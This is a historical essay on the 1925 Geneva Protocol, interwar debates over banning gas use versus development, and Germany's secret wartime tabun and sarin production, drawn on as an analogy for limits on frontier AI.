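# Secret nerve agents and unused gas stocks in the Second World War, and what they suggest for limits on AI

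## War gases and the rules in force in 1939

In the late 1930s German chemists discovered the first nerve agents, which were far more lethal than the gases of 1914–18, and during the Second World War Germany secretly produced one of them, tabun, in quantity. The Allies built up large stocks of older war gases, mainly mustard gas. Neither side used gas against the other on the battlefield. The treaty in force, the Geneva Protocol of 1925, banned the use of gas in war but left states free to research, make and store it. Rules for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time) could in principle follow the same pattern, limiting how people use a system but not whether they build it. Most proposed agreements on AI would limit building instead. Whether the wartime case is a useful guide depends first on what the gases did, what the treaty required, and which governments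 it bound.

### The gases

A war gas is a toxic chemical that armed forces spread to injure or kill. Despite the name, mustard gas and the nerve agents are liquids at ordinary temperatures, and they do their harm as vapour, spray or droplets.

A declaration signed at The Hague in 1899 outlawed asphyxiating gases in war, and a second Hague conference in 1907 prohibited poison and poisoned weapons. Large-scale gas warfare nevertheless began at Ypres, Belgium, in 1915, and both sides took it up. *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, a summary by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, puts the toll from gas in the First World War at more than 100,000 deaths and more than a million casualties.

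Phosgene, a choking agent, caused most of those deaths. It damages the lining of the lungs, which then fill with fluid, often after several hours in which the victim feels fairly well. Because it does nearly all its harm when inhaled, a good mask with a charcoal filter is enough protection.

Mustard gas, which Germany introduced in 1917, is an oily liquid that blisters the skin, inflames the eyes and burns the airways. Contact is usually painless, and the injuries appear hours later. Mustard killed only a small share of the people it injured, but it put many out of action for weeks. Soldiers need protective clothing as well as a mask, and someone has to decontaminate whatever the liquid has touched.

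Armies sorted gases by how long they stayed dangerous where they fell. Phosgene, a non-persistent gas, usually disperses quickly, so attackers could gas a position and then move into it. Mustard is persistent and can remain on ground and equipment for days, or longer in cold weather. This made it useful for keeping an enemy off ground that an army did not plan to cross soon itself. An army's interest in gas therefore depended a good deal on whether it expected to advance or defend, and that changed for every major belligerent between 1939 and 1945.

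Nerve agents work differently. A nerve makes a muscle contract by releasing a chemical messenger, acetylcholine. An enzyme called acetylcholinesterase then breaks the messenger down almost at once, and the muscle relaxes. A nerve agent bonds to the enzyme at the spot where the breakdown happens and blocks it, so acetylcholine builds up and keeps signaling to muscles and glands.

The excess acetylcholine causes the symptoms. Someone who inhales the vapour may first notice narrowed pupils, a running nose and a tight chest, sometimes in under a minute. Drooling, vomiting, twitching and convulsions follow, and a large dose can kill within minutes because breathing fails. The liquid can also enter through the skin. Doctors now treat the poisoning with atropine, which counters the excess acetylcholine, and with drugs called oximes, which can free the enzyme.

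Phosgene and mustard injure by destroying tissue, whereas a very small amount of nerve agent disables a control mechanism on which the whole body depends. The same group of German chemists found tabun in 1936 and sarin, a more toxic relative, soon afterwards. Both are considered non-persistent compared with mustard, though tabun evaporates more slowly.

### The Geneva Protocol as a contract

The Protocol is barely a page long and, somewhat unusually, sets out its ban in the preamble, which records that civilised opinion has condemned the wartime use of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" and "all analogous liquids, materials or devices". In the operative paragraph, the parties "accept this prohibition", extend it to bacteriological warfare, and "agree to be bound as between themselves". The description of the forbidden weapons is broad enough that nobody had to amend it when new ones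 appeared. For example, using tabun in war would have been a clear breach, even though it was unknown in 1925.

Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, a centenary history of the treaty, reads the phrase "as between themselves" as making the Protocol a contract in which each state's pledge to another held only while the other kept its own. If one belligerent used gas, its victim could therefore lawfully use gas in return. A state also owed nothing under the Protocol to an enemy that had never joined, or to an opponent that other governments did not recognise as a state, such as a colony or an insurgent force. Under the later treaties on biological and chemical weapons, each party instead promises "never under any circumstances" to do what the treaty forbids, whatever others do.

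Many governments explicitly reserved a right to retaliate when they ratified the Protocol. Britain's reservation released it from the Protocol towards any enemy whose forces, "or the armed forces of whose allies", broke the prohibition. France and the Soviet Union made similar declarations. Read literally, the clause about allies could have freed Britain to use gas against Germany even if only a German ally had broken the prohibition, and had done so elsewhere.

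Lawyers usually describe the result as a ban on first use, but they differ slightly over the source of that limit. The difference could have mattered for Germany, which ratified without any reservation. NTI traces the first-use reading to the reservations. On that view, a state that made none might have had no right to answer gas with gas. Zanders treats the reservations as underlining what the contract already implied, which would have left Germany as free to retaliate as Britain. The German government settled the matter for practical purposes in September 1939, when it explicitly claimed the right to retaliate.

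The Protocol put no limit on research, production or storage, and it provided for no inspectors, reporting or penalties. According to NTI, its drafters included no means of verification (a way for the parties to check on one another) because it was a rule of warfare, not an arms control agreement. A government could therefore develop, produce and stockpile new gases in secret without violating the Protocol.

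### Parties in 1939

Every great power except the United States and Japan had joined the protocol before the war, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use in War of Asphyxiating, Poisonous or Other Gases*. The dates below come from the entry of the same title in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. The last column follows NTI's list of reservations.

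| State | Party from | Reserved a right to reply in kind |
|---|---|---|
| France | May 1926 | Yes |
| Italy | April 1928 | No |
| Soviet Union | April 1928 | Yes |
| Poland | February 1929 | No |
| Germany | April 1929 | No |
| China | August 1929 | No |
| United Kingdom | April 1930 | Yes |
| Japan | May 1970 | Not a party in 1939 |
| United States | April 1975 | Not a party in 1939 |

(Some lists give 1952 for China. That is when the People's Republic declared that it took over the earlier government's accession.)

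Both absentees had signed in 1925, but the Protocol bound a state only once it had ratified. The US Senate Foreign Relations Committee reported in favour of the treaty in 1926, but the Army's Chemical Warfare Service and the chemical industry lobbied hard against it, and the full Senate never voted.

So the pledges covered some pairs of enemies but not others. The Protocol bound Germany and Britain not to use gas against each other from the first day of their war, and it bound Germany and the Soviet Union in the same way from June 1941. Germany and the United States had no such obligation to each other. President Roosevelt partly filled that gap on 8 June 1943, a year and a half after his country entered the war, by declaring that the United States would not use such weapons "unless they are first used by our enemies". This was national policy, but in substance it matched what Britain and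 France had bound themselves to by treaty.

### The assurances of September 1939

On 3 September 1939, the day they went to war, Britain and France published a joint declaration on how they meant to fight. Lord Mottistone read it to the House of Lords ten days later (Hansard, 1939). Most of it dealt with bombing, in answer to Roosevelt's appeal to spare civilians. The two governments also reaffirmed that they would abide by the Geneva Protocol and said they would ask Germany for the same assurance. They reserved the right to act as they saw fit if the enemy broke any of the restrictions.

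The British ambassador in Berlin delivered the question when he broke off relations and asked for his passports. Germany replied through the Swiss Minister in London, who was looking after German interests there. Lord Halifax, the Foreign Secretary, read a translation to the Lords on 14 September (Hansard, 1939). Germany said it would observe the Protocol's prohibitions for the duration of the war, but reserved "full liberty of action" if the enemy infringed them. R. A. Butler, a junior Foreign Office minister, told the Commons that November that the message had arrived on 9 September (Hansard, 1939). In March 1941 he dated the assurance to 8 September and maintained that Germany was still bound by it (Hansard, 1941).

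Lord Strabolgi asked whether the German promise covered every front, including Poland, or only the war with Britain. Halifax replied that he knew only the wording and could find no limit in it. His evidence was rather thin, because the phrase he quoted, about all the governments taking part in the hostilities, came from Hitler's separate message to Roosevelt about bombing. The note on gas had no such phrase, although it had no geographical limit either.

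In that message on bombing, Hitler told Roosevelt that the German air force had orders to attack only military objectives, on condition that opposing air forces did the same. Britain and France attached the same kind of condition to their own promise on bombing. So in the first days of the war the governments exchanged public, conditional promises about both bombing civilians and using gas. The promises about bombing were in doubt almost immediately. On 13 September Halifax told the Lords of unconfirmed reports that the German High Command intended to bomb open towns in Poland, and within a few years both sides were attacking whole cities from the air. The promises about gas held until the German surrender. Since both sets of promises took the same form, that form alone can hardly explain why gas was kept off the battlefield.

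### What "non-use" covers

For historians of this episode, "non-use" has to mean that there were no deliberate gas attacks between Germany and the Western Allies, or between Germany and the Soviet Union, during the war of 1939–45. This definition excludes accidental releases from damaged stocks. It also excludes a great deal of other gassing, some of it on an enormous scale.

Italy used poison gas in its war against Ethiopia in 1935–36, although it had been a party to the Protocol since 1928 and Ethiopia joined in the first days of the invasion. Japan used gas repeatedly against Chinese forces in the war that began in 1937. Germany murdered millions of people, most of them Jews, in its extermination camps with carbon monoxide and hydrogen cyanide.

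Of these, only the Italian attacks plainly broke the Protocol. Japan had not ratified it, and the murder of captive civilians was a different kind of crime, outside a treaty about weapons that states used against each other in war. The State Department's statement that states "generally observed" the Protocol in the Second World War is therefore defensible, but it would be badly wrong to conclude that they generally refrained from using gas. Any account of wartime restraint has to explain why the German government murdered civilians with gas in the camps while holding back from using it on the battlefield.

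### Use limits and development limits

The Protocol was a use limit, a rule on what people may do with a technology once it exists. A development limit is a rule on researching, building or training the technology at all. Germany had also been under a partial development limit. Articles 171 and 172 of the 1919 Treaty of Versailles, which Zanders summarises, forbade it to possess, manufacture or import chemical weapons, and required it to disclose how it had made the ones it used in the First World War. But those articles applied only to Germany, a defeated country, and Hitler repudiated the treaty's military clauses in 1935, the year before the discovery of tabun. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 placed both kinds of limit on all its parties.

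Limits on use and limits on development differ in how breaches are discovered. If a state breaks a limit on using gas, its enemy can examine the casualties and, if it has kept stocks of its own, retaliate in kind. A state that breaks a limit on development does so in a laboratory or factory, where the other parties will probably miss it without inspections. The Protocol could work, though imperfectly, without inspectors, whereas the 1993 convention contains elaborate verification measures, as SIPRI (1997), the Stockholm peace research institute, noted in a fact sheet when the convention came into force. However, a government could comply fully with the Protocol while filling its depots with gas shells, and several did.

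## Why the negotiators of the 1920s banned use but not research

The diplomats who drafted the Protocol knew that it left governments free to stockpile gas. Between 1920 and 1925, officers, chemists and politicians considered limits on research, manufacture and trade, and rejected all of them. They doubted that anyone could supervise a laboratory or tell a gas factory from a dye works. The great powers also wanted to keep their gas programmes.

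### What the military experts advised

Lord Robert Cecil, a British politician and one of the main architects of the League of Nations, did more than anyone to get gas onto the League's agenda. Britain put the first question about gas to the League's Council in July 1920. The answer came from the Permanent Advisory Commission, whose members were all military officers from countries on the Council.

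Zanders recounts that the officers thought gas was cruel, but no crueler than some other weapons if armies used it only against combatants. Using it against anyone else would be "barbarous and inexcusable". They thought restricting peacetime production would not restrict use in war, presumably because a country with a chemical industry could start making gas once the fighting began. They also thought banning laboratory research was out of the question. They considered a ban on use a problem for international lawyers.

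The Council condemned the use of gas anyway, partly because the press knew the subject was on its agenda, and asked the officers to look again at ways of controlling production. A year later Cecil was complaining that nothing had happened. Meanwhile René Viviani, a French delegate to the League's Assembly, had argued that nobody could prevent the use of gas without preventing its manufacture, which would be even harder to do than for guns. If he was right, a ban on use alone, like the later Protocol, would achieve very little.

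The next attempt took place outside the League. From November 1921 to February 1922 the United States hosted a conference in Washington on naval armaments, and a sub-committee of experts from the United States, Britain, France, Italy and Japan took up gas. It kept no minutes. Its memorandum of 6 January 1922, which Zanders reproduces, is probably the fullest statement from the period of why governments could not limit the weapon:

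- Gas was so powerful against an unprepared army that no nation dared join an agreement which an unscrupulous enemy might break.
- High explosives give off gases with similar effects. After the first battle each side would find men who seemed to have died of gas, and either could use this as an excuse to begin gas warfare in earnest.
- Research that might discover new gases "can not be prohibited, restricted, or supervised".
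- Several war gases had large and growing peacetime uses, so nobody could restrict their manufacture. Some delegates thought that laws might cap the quantities of certain gases, but most considered even that impracticable.

The experts therefore proposed banning gas attacks on cities and other large groups of civilians, but placing no limit on the use of gas against armed forces. This would have made gas a lawful battlefield weapon.

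Only the last two objections are about development. The first two apply just as strongly to a ban on use, and the experts thought neither such a ban nor controls on research would work.

The American delegation overruled the experts, including its own, who according to one Japanese writer of the time firmly supported unrestricted use. President Harding had given the delegation an advisory committee of prominent citizens to connect it with public opinion, and this committee wanted to abolish chemical warfare altogether. The General Board of the US Navy, which thought gas might become efficient enough to endanger civilisation, also wanted abolition, according to The Trench's article on the negotiations, *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol*.

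Elihu Root, a former Secretary of State, drafted a resolution to replace the experts' proposal. He drew on Article 171 of the Treaty of Versailles, which describes the use of gas as prohibited and, on that ground, forbids Germany to manufacture it. Root kept the wording about use but left out the ban on manufacture. With small changes, his text became Article V of a treaty on submarines and noxious gases.

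Root granted that governments might break such a rule under the stress of war, but he expected public opinion to punish them for it. Sir Robert Borden, the Canadian delegate, was less hopeful. He wrote afterwards that every inquiry had shown "the practical impossibility of preventing in time of peace preparations" for making gas on a large scale. Even countries that never meant to use gas therefore had to keep studying how to resist it and, if necessary, retaliate. Borden still supported the rule because he didn't think these difficulties should stop anyone from condemning the use of gas.

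France signed the treaty but disliked its clauses on submarines and never ratified it, so it did not come into force.

### Cecil's plan to publish

Cecil had meanwhile tried another approach, proposing in 1921 that the League consider asking the world's scientists to publish their discoveries about poison gas. If governments could not stop the research, they might at least remove the advantage of doing it in secret. He argued that once every nation knew about a new gas, using it would become impracticable and therefore unlikely.

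The Assembly adopted the idea unanimously and passed it to the Temporary Mixed Commission, whose members sat as private individuals, not government delegates. The Commission asked the League's Committee on Intellectual Co-operation how to persuade scientists to take part. The Committee replied in 1922 that it could not suggest a method. The Commission then dropped the appeal, adding that issuing it would not make gas warfare less likely anyway.

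The plan had two fairly serious weaknesses. A government that intended to use a new gas had the most to gain by keeping its chemists quiet, and the League had no way of detecting the omission. Potential attackers could also have learned from the published research how to make the gas, possibly long before anyone had found a defence. Cecil seems to have recognised the second problem, and his fallback was to publish what new gases would do to people but not how to make them.

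In 1925 Hungary's delegate, Zoltán Baranyai, proposed a narrower version in which governments would publish only their discoveries about protection. *The Geneva Protocol at 90, Part 1* (Arms Control Law, 2015) recounts that critics thought rules on defence would imply that gas warfare might still happen, which would weaken the moral force of banning it. Hungary withdrew the proposal.

Cecil's fallback did at least produce a report in 1924. A special committee of the League had written to thirteen scientists, and four chemists and four bacteriologists had replied. The experts did not rule out the discovery of new poisons that acted on other functions of the body, but they thought it unlikely, mainly because the gases of the First World War had been ordinary industrial chemicals. They were more worried about a hostile neighbour with a large chemical industry, which could research gases in secret,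 manufacture them in any of its chemical works, and launch a surprise attack on an unprotected population.

The first judgement held for twelve years, until the discovery of tabun. The second was fairly accurate about what Germany went on to do, except for the attack itself. It is hard to say whether a better forecast would have changed anything, because military experts had ruled out limits on research in 1920 and 1922, before the chemists gave any opinion on what research might find.

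The League never officially released the report. Its Council left it to governments to publicise the subject at home, and as far as Zanders could establish, no country published the report.

### From an export ban to a ban on use

A conference in Geneva on the arms trade took up gas again in May 1925. Theodore Burton, who led the American delegation, proposed banning the export of gases intended for war. This was the only limit on gas, other than a ban on its use, that the conference seriously considered, and it failed for two main reasons.

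One reason was that the same substances and factories serve both civil and military purposes, a problem now called dual use. General de Marinis of Italy, who reported for the conference's military committee, quoted two of the chemists the League had consulted. André Mayer of the Collège de France saw very little difference between making medicines and making war gases. J. E. Zanetti of Columbia University said chemical factories could switch to war production "almost overnight". The French Colonel Réquin thought a treaty might forbid the sale of certain gas-filled shells, but never the sale of the chemicals themselves.

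The other reason was that an export ban would have left countries with a chemical industry free to make all the gas they wanted, while countries without one could neither make it nor buy it. Greece, Turkey and Brazil raised this objection. Many European governments worried less about how many states had gas than about one state having far more than the rest. Some thought they would be safer if they sold gas technology to weaker countries or helped them build factories.

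The law was another difficulty, as Zanders explains in a second account of the conference. The draft convention allowed governments to license exports of any weapon whose use international law did not prohibit, and the legal committee could not agree that international law prohibited the use of gas. The Washington treaty was not in force, and Article 171 applied only to Germany. De Marinis concluded that a trade ban was much less important than a general promise not to use gas, and that without such a promise the ban would mostly benefit the producers.

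The delegates therefore took Article V from the stalled Washington treaty, extended it to bacteriological warfare at Poland's request, and signed it as a separate protocol on 17 June. They left out the export ban.

A ban on use avoided both of the main difficulties. Phosgene in a dye works may or may not be a weapon, but there is no doubt once it has been fired in a shell. A country without a chemical industry also gave up no more by making the promise than Germany did. But the delegates did nothing about the secret research that the League's own experts had warned of the year before. Arms Control Law reports that the share of independent states with an offensive gas programme was never higher than on the eve of the Second World War.

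Dual use was less of an obstacle than the negotiators of 1925 believed. Experts on later League committees developed the general purpose criterion, which bans toxic chemicals according to the purpose for which someone makes or holds them, so nobody has to list the forbidden substances. The Trench traces its first complete version to the draft treaty before the failed disarmament conference of 1932–34, and the same rule is central to the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. But the rule only defines what is banned. Someone still has to find out what a factory's owners intend, and in the 1920s no great power was offering to let foreigners inspect its chemical works.

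### The ban on German gas

Germany was a partial exception because of the Versailles ban. Article 171 also covered equipment specially intended for making, storing or using gas. It did not mention research, and a chemist who prepared a few grams of mustard gas to test a mask was at most a borderline violator. Article 172 gave the German government three months to disclose its wartime gases and explosives. The other defeated powers accepted similar bans.

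The British had wanted much more, and in April 1919 they proposed that Germany hand over every relevant chemical process, including plant drawings and research reports. They argued that Germany's near-monopoly in dyes would otherwise let it restart gas production quickly. President Wilson suspected that they were really after commercial secrets. He had some grounds, since chemical companies on both sides of the Atlantic were campaigning for the proposal and stood to gain from German processes. A second British draft included a right to inspect all the plants concerned, but the final text of Article 172 left it out. Zanders is not surprised, because France had already expressed strong doubts that such inspections would work. Without that right, the Allies could never be certain that Germany had told them everything.

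Other articles of the treaty provided for inspections in Germany. The Inter-Allied Military Commission of Control arrived in 1920 to supervise the surrender and destruction of forbidden weapons, and its officers visited depots and factories, often despite obstruction. Inspections largely stopped in 1923, when France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr, and resumed the following year. The commission left on 31 January 1927. After that the League had the right to order investigations but never did.

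*Chemical Warfare Installations in the Munsterlager Area* reconstructs what the German army did in these years. Mills, who wrote it, was a British wing commander whose team questioned German gas specialists in the spring of 1945. The table shows their account alongside the state of Allied control.

| Year | German army gas work | Allied control |
|---|---|---|
| 1924 | Three staff study known gases, to obtain data on protection | Inspectors in Germany |
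| 1925 | Five staff | Inspectors in Germany |
| 1927 | Group moves to the army's weapons office, without growing | Inspectors leave in January |
| 1928 | Field trials begin in the Soviet Union, with about 30 people | None |
| 1932–33 | Soviet trials end | None |
| 1934 | Expansion begins; search for new gases under way | None |
| 1937 | 80 staff in the central office | Hitler has repudiated the military clauses |
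| 1938 | 120 staff in the central office | As in 1937 |

The field trials took place at Tomka, near Volsk on the Volga, and dealt mainly with mustard gas. They were part of a wider secret partnership between the German and Soviet militaries. According to War on the Rocks' *Sowing the Wind*, the two militaries began setting up joint bases in 1925 and devoted two of them to producing chemical weapons. The partnership let German officers and industrialists develop weapons out of sight of the Allies and gave the Soviet Union manufacturing expertise and military training, according to New Books Network's *Faustian Bargain*, which summarises the work of the historian Ian Johnson.

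Tomka did not violate the Geneva Protocol. Even Article 171, read literally, covered only manufacture "in Germany", although another article forbade Germany to send military missions abroad. When the trials ended, the army sent Major General Richter to close the site, then ordered him to find a testing ground in Germany. He chose Raubkammer, on the heath near Munster in the north of the country.

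### Whether development limits failed

Germany evaded the ban, kept its expertise and was testing mustard gas within nine years of signing the treaty. The simplest reading is that Borden and the officers of 1920 were right that nobody can stop a determined industrial country from preparing for gas warfare.

The dates support a narrower conclusion, that for well over a decade German gas work was very small compared with what followed. While the inspectors were in Germany, the army's gas group consisted of a handful of chemists. Field trials began only after the inspectors left, and then in another country. The search for new gases and the growth in staff came after Hitler took power and the government decided to rearm.

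It is uncertain how much of this was due to the ban, since the treaty also limited the army to 100,000 men and money was short. Mills's account also deserves some suspicion, because his witnesses were prisoners with an interest in describing their early work as defensive, and the most important recent documents had been burned or had otherwise disappeared before his team arrived. If two of the joint bases were for production, the programme was larger than those witnesses suggested.

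Applying the ban only to Germany did clear harm. The treaty described German disarmament as a first step towards "a general limitation of the armaments of all nations", but the Allies kept their gas. This gave Germany a grievance, and made it difficult for the Allies to defend in the League a rule they did not apply to themselves. The ban also left the Soviet Union, which was not a party to the treaty, free to offer Germany a testing ground at Tomka. A ban that covered both countries, with inspectors in both, would have made testing there much riskier.

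But better inspection alone would not have been enough. In December 1926, press reports about the secret military cooperation helped bring down the German government, most of whose members had known little about it, yet the cooperation then grew. The Allies had agreed that same month to end their inspections, and they withdrew their officers in January as planned. They had learned of at least part of the evasion but did not think it worth a confrontation. Versailles is therefore good evidence that a development limit fails when it binds only one side, when the inspectors leave and when nobody acts on violations. It is much weaker evidence about a mutual limit with lasting inspection, because no government tried one.

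The stage of development that a limit is meant to stop also matters. The chemist who found tabun was looking for insecticides, so an inspector searching for gas weapons would probably have had no reason to visit his laboratory, and probably would not have understood the work there. But making tabun in quantity took a large factory, special equipment and a plant for filling shells and bombs, all of which Article 171 had forbidden.

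## Germany's secret tabun and sarin programme

In 1934, Gerhard Schrader, a chemist at the German company IG Farben, began looking for a chemical to kill aphids. He worked on organophosphates, a family of phosphorus compounds, many of which block the enzyme acetylcholinesterase. Insects and people both depend on this enzyme, so the search was likely to turn up substances that poisoned both. It eventually led to parathion, a successful insecticide, and to the nerve agents tabun and sarin.

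The discovery of tabun is usually dated to 23 December 1936, including in Ouvry's *Le développement des gaz neurotoxiques dans l'Allemagne du IIIe Reich*, a history by a French supplier of protective equipment. Schrader soon poisoned himself with it by accident. A single drop left him with breathing and vision problems for weeks, according to BrainFacts' *Chemical Warfare's Attack on the Brain*. Tabun was too dangerous for farmers to handle.

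### The report to the army and the secret patent

German firms had to report discoveries of possible military value, and IG Farben told the army's weapons office about Schrader's work, but accounts disagree on when. In one chronology, the firm reported it in 1935 and the army began laboratory tests in 1936. Those dates can't be right for tabun if Schrader first made it on 23 December 1936. IG Farben may have first reported an earlier compound, and the army may already have been following the work when Schrader made tabun.

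According to Weapons and Warfare, a popular military history website, Schrader later demonstrated tabun to the army in Berlin, and the army made the research secret and funded more of it. Army scientists named the substance after the German word for taboo, according to the Science History Institute's *Know Your World War I Chemical Weapons*.

IG Farben still had a commercial reason to want a patent, since related compounds might sell as insecticides. A patent normally gives the inventor a temporary monopoly in return for publishing the invention. The army could not accept publication, so the authorities kept the patent secret. This protected the firm's claim while hiding the chemistry from almost everyone else.

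Lord Robert Cecil's plan of 1921 had depended on chemists publishing this kind of discovery, but by the late 1930s Schrader could not legally have done so. He wrote after the war that his work on toxic substances "never complied with my wishes", as quoted by the Collaborative for Health and Environment. He had a good motive to say so by then, though he did return to crop protection.

### Spandau, sarin and soman

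The army moved the military side of the work into its own laboratories. Schmaltz (2017), in *Chemical Weapons Research on Soldiers and Concentration Camp Inmates in Nazi Germany*, describes three army centres for gas research with more than 1,000 employees between them. The largest, the testing ground at Raubkammer, employed 500 people on average and 800 at its peak in 1944. A headquarters in Berlin employed 143 on average.

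The remaining centre was the Army Gas Protection Laboratory, which had 450 staff and was in the citadel at Spandau, on the edge of Berlin. Despite its name, it also developed new weapons. One of its laboratories worked on sarin and tabun, and another on sarin alone. The centre had test chambers of up to 1,000 cubic metres and a toxicology institute that experimented on animals and people. From 1939 the army tested tabun at both Spandau and Raubkammer.

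Schrader had found sarin in 1938, while still researching insecticides. He reported that its toxicity was "astonishingly high" compared with known substances (quoted in International Churchill Society, 2022). The word "sarin" combines letters from the names of four people connected with the work. Accounts agree on Schrader, Otto Ambros of IG Farben and a man called van der Linde, but some take the "r" from Rüdiger, an army officer, and others from a chemist called Ritter.

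Richard Kuhn's group at the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Medical Research in Heidelberg discovered soman in 1944, much too late for Germany to build a factory for it. Popular accounts, including those of BrainFacts and the Collaborative for Health and Environment, often wrongly credit Schrader with soman as well. Kuhn had won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for 1938 for his work on vitamins and related compounds, and Ouvry credits him with working out how nerve agents act on acetylcholinesterase.

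Unlike tabun and sarin, which came from Schrader's search for insecticides, soman came from a group already doing military research on nerve agents. A development limit, if enforced, would have been much more likely to stop that group's work than Schrader's.

### Who built and ran Dyhernfurth

Otto Ambros, who managed IG Farben's part in tabun production, testified at Nuremberg that on 7 September 1939 the army high command ordered him and two colleagues to build a tabun plant. Mazal Library's *Nuernberg Military Tribunal, Volume VII* reproduces his testimony. A day or two later, Germany assured Britain that it would observe the Geneva Protocol, which banned using chemical weapons but not making them.

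Ambros dated the choice of site to 12 December 1939. Dyhernfurth, now Brzeg Dolny in Poland, lies on the Oder near Breslau (Wrocław). The work there involved several organisations:

| Task | Organisation |
|---|---|
| Ordering the plant and taking the output | Army high command, for the German state |
| Buying and holding the property | Montan, a holding company that belonged to the army |
| Construction | Luranil, an IG Farben building company |
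| Operation | Anorgana, an IG Farben subsidiary |

The state paid for the factory and bore the financial risk, while IG Farben supplied the chemists and managers. The army and the firm had equal numbers of representatives on Anorgana's board, and Ambros ran its business. He told the court, "The plant belonged to the Reich. The customer was the Reich." He said the tabun factory could not make a profit, although Anorgana's plant at Gendorf in Bavaria did make a profit on other chemicals, and the state took half of it.

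In another extract in the Mazal Library collection, Ambros said the state had to build new factories because IG Farben refused on principle to make poison gas in its own. This is hard to believe as a general claim, because IG Farben had war gas plants at Ludwigshafen and Uerdingen, and workers at Ludwigshafen filled phosgene directly into bombs. As a defendant, Ambros benefited from presenting the firm as a reluctant contractor.

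In Mazal Library's *Nuernberg Military Tribunal, Volume VIII*, the judges found that IG Farben was responsible for over 75 percent of planned German poison gas capacity on 1 September 1939. By December 1942 a German government office put its share at 90 percent. So although the state owned the tabun plant, it couldn't easily have built or run one without the company.

### What delayed production

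Output began in June 1942, two and a half years after Ambros and his colleagues settled on the site. Montan only began buying the land in 1940. The builders then had to design a large plant for a product nobody had made in quantity. Some of the materials corroded ordinary equipment, and even a small leak of the product could kill.

The plant could produce 1,000 tonnes a month in 1944, but its output over the whole period averaged about 400 tonnes a month. It is unclear how much of the shortfall was due to accidents, shortages or a slow start.

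Better records survive for Orgacid's mustard gas factory at Ammendorf, near Halle. It cut or stopped production at various times because it lacked storage space, enough workers or enough intermediate chemicals from its suppliers. In December 1941 so many of its workers were ill that part of the factory closed for three weeks. Dyhernfurth, which made a much more dangerous product, probably had at least some of the same problems.

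At a conference with Hitler in May 1943, the army proposed expanding tabun production. But Ambros testified that the army withdrew the plan a few months later, according to a transcript on the French history website PHDN.

Sarin production was further behind. In May 1943 the planners decided to put the main sarin factory, with a capacity of 500 tonnes a month, at Falkenhagen, east of Berlin. The army's research department already had a half-built plant there for an incendiary called N-Stoff. The department found that a sarin factory was beyond its abilities, and IG Farben took over the site that September.

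The factory had a budget of about 44 million reichsmarks, but the builders had spent only 380,000 by January 1944. The N-Stoff plant had cost more than 61 million by the end of March without producing anything, and in July the SS took it over on Hitler's orders. The planners expected to start making sarin in the spring or summer of 1945, but by February the Soviet army was so close that the staff loaded the equipment onto trains and left.

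Falkenhagen is some evidence that a secret programme can be badly run even with political backing. By the end of the war, Germany had known about sarin for seven years but still had no full-scale factory for it. Technical difficulty was one reason, and rivalry between the army's researchers, IG Farben and the SS probably contributed.

### How much tabun and sarin

The best figures come from the armaments ministry's committee on war gases, which Ambros directed from 1943, according to his evidence in the Mazal Library collection. Several of its lists from 1943 and 1944 survive in the German Federal Archives. Together with other wartime records, they give the following totals for the Second World War:

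| Gas | German output (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| All war gases | 69,500 |
| Mustard gas, all types | 30,148 |
| Tabun | 12,753 |
| Sarin | About 0.5 |

Tabun was about 18 percent of the total, and Germany made more than twice as much mustard gas as tabun. Ammendorf alone produced 25,976 tonnes of mustard gas. For comparison, German factories made 47,400 tonnes of war gases in the First World War.

The tabun figure is more precise than the evidence supports. The committee's last known lists date from December 1944, so they can't fully cover January 1945, when production ended. Managers also had some incentive to report good results. But officials kept these records for their own planning, and the total is plausible for a plant of this size. A range of 12,000 to 13,000 tonnes is probably the safest estimate.

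Many popular accounts give about 12,000 tons, which is close enough, but they often attach the number to something else:

- Weapons and Warfare has an estimated 12,000 tons of tabun "discovered at the end of the war". That was roughly the amount produced, and the stock left in 1945 is a separate question.
- *The Nazis Developed Sarin Gas But Hitler Was Afraid to Use It*, on the History Channel's website, gives 12,000 tons in a passage about sarin. No German factory made sarin on anything like that scale.
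- The International Churchill Society has Germany raising its output of all war gases to 12,000 tons a month. At that rate it would have passed its total for the entire war within six months. The figure may be a garbled estimate of capacity.

Some reference texts, including one posted in the online forum thread *U.S. Military Taught Officers*, give a range of 10,000 to 30,000 tons for tabun without clear sources. The lower figure is a fair rounding, but the upper one has no visible support in the production records. It may come from multiplying capacity by time, since 1,000 tonnes a month from June 1942 to January 1945 would be about 32,000 tonnes. This is a guess, but it would explain why the figure is so far above what the plant reported.

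The forum text gives a range of 500 kilograms to 10 tons for sarin. The low figure matches the half tonne made at a pilot plant at Heidkrug, in the Raubkammer testing ground. The high figure may come from confusion with another agent, Excelsior, because the same plant made 10 tonnes of it. Other laboratories may have made small, unrecorded batches of sarin, so half a tonne is best taken as the documented amount.

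Other mistakes have made sarin production look further advanced than it was. Christina Eibl's 1999 thesis on the chemist Peter Adolf Thiessen placed the half tonne at Falkenhagen, probably because of a misunderstanding in a phone call with another researcher. British investigators at Raubkammer identified empty bombs with three green rings as former sarin bombs, but three rings meant tabun.

The English version of *Chemical Warfare Agents and Zyklon B*, by BASF, one of the firms that succeeded IG Farben, reads as though the sarin plants at Dyhernfurth and Falkenhagen started up at the end of the war. This may be a poor translation of a German sentence meaning that they had not started by then. The Falkenhagen plant certainly never ran. At Dyhernfurth, builders were working on a smaller plant for 100 tonnes a month, and there is no good evidence that it produced a usable quantity. WW2 Aerial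 Recon Studies, a website on wartime air photographs, describes Dyhernfurth as expanding in 1944 to make sarin, which probably refers to this construction work.

### Bombs and shells

Germany filled most of its gas munitions at separate army and air force depots, but tabun was too risky to move in bulk. Workers at Dyhernfurth, where it was made, loaded it into bombs and shells, which munitions trains then carried to the depots.

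Each month the filling plant could handle either 770,000 light howitzer shells, 250,000 heavy ones or 12,500 bombs. Adding these figures together would badly overstate what the plant could fill in a month. They are also capacities rather than actual output, so multiplying them by 32 months would not give the size of the stockpile.

Most of the 12,753 tonnes of tabun presumably went into munitions, since the Dyhernfurth plant existed to deliver filled weapons. Historians sometimes treat the whole amount this way, but the plant also had storage for unfilled tabun. The production total doesn't show how much was in the tanks at any one time, or how the rest was divided between bombs and shells.

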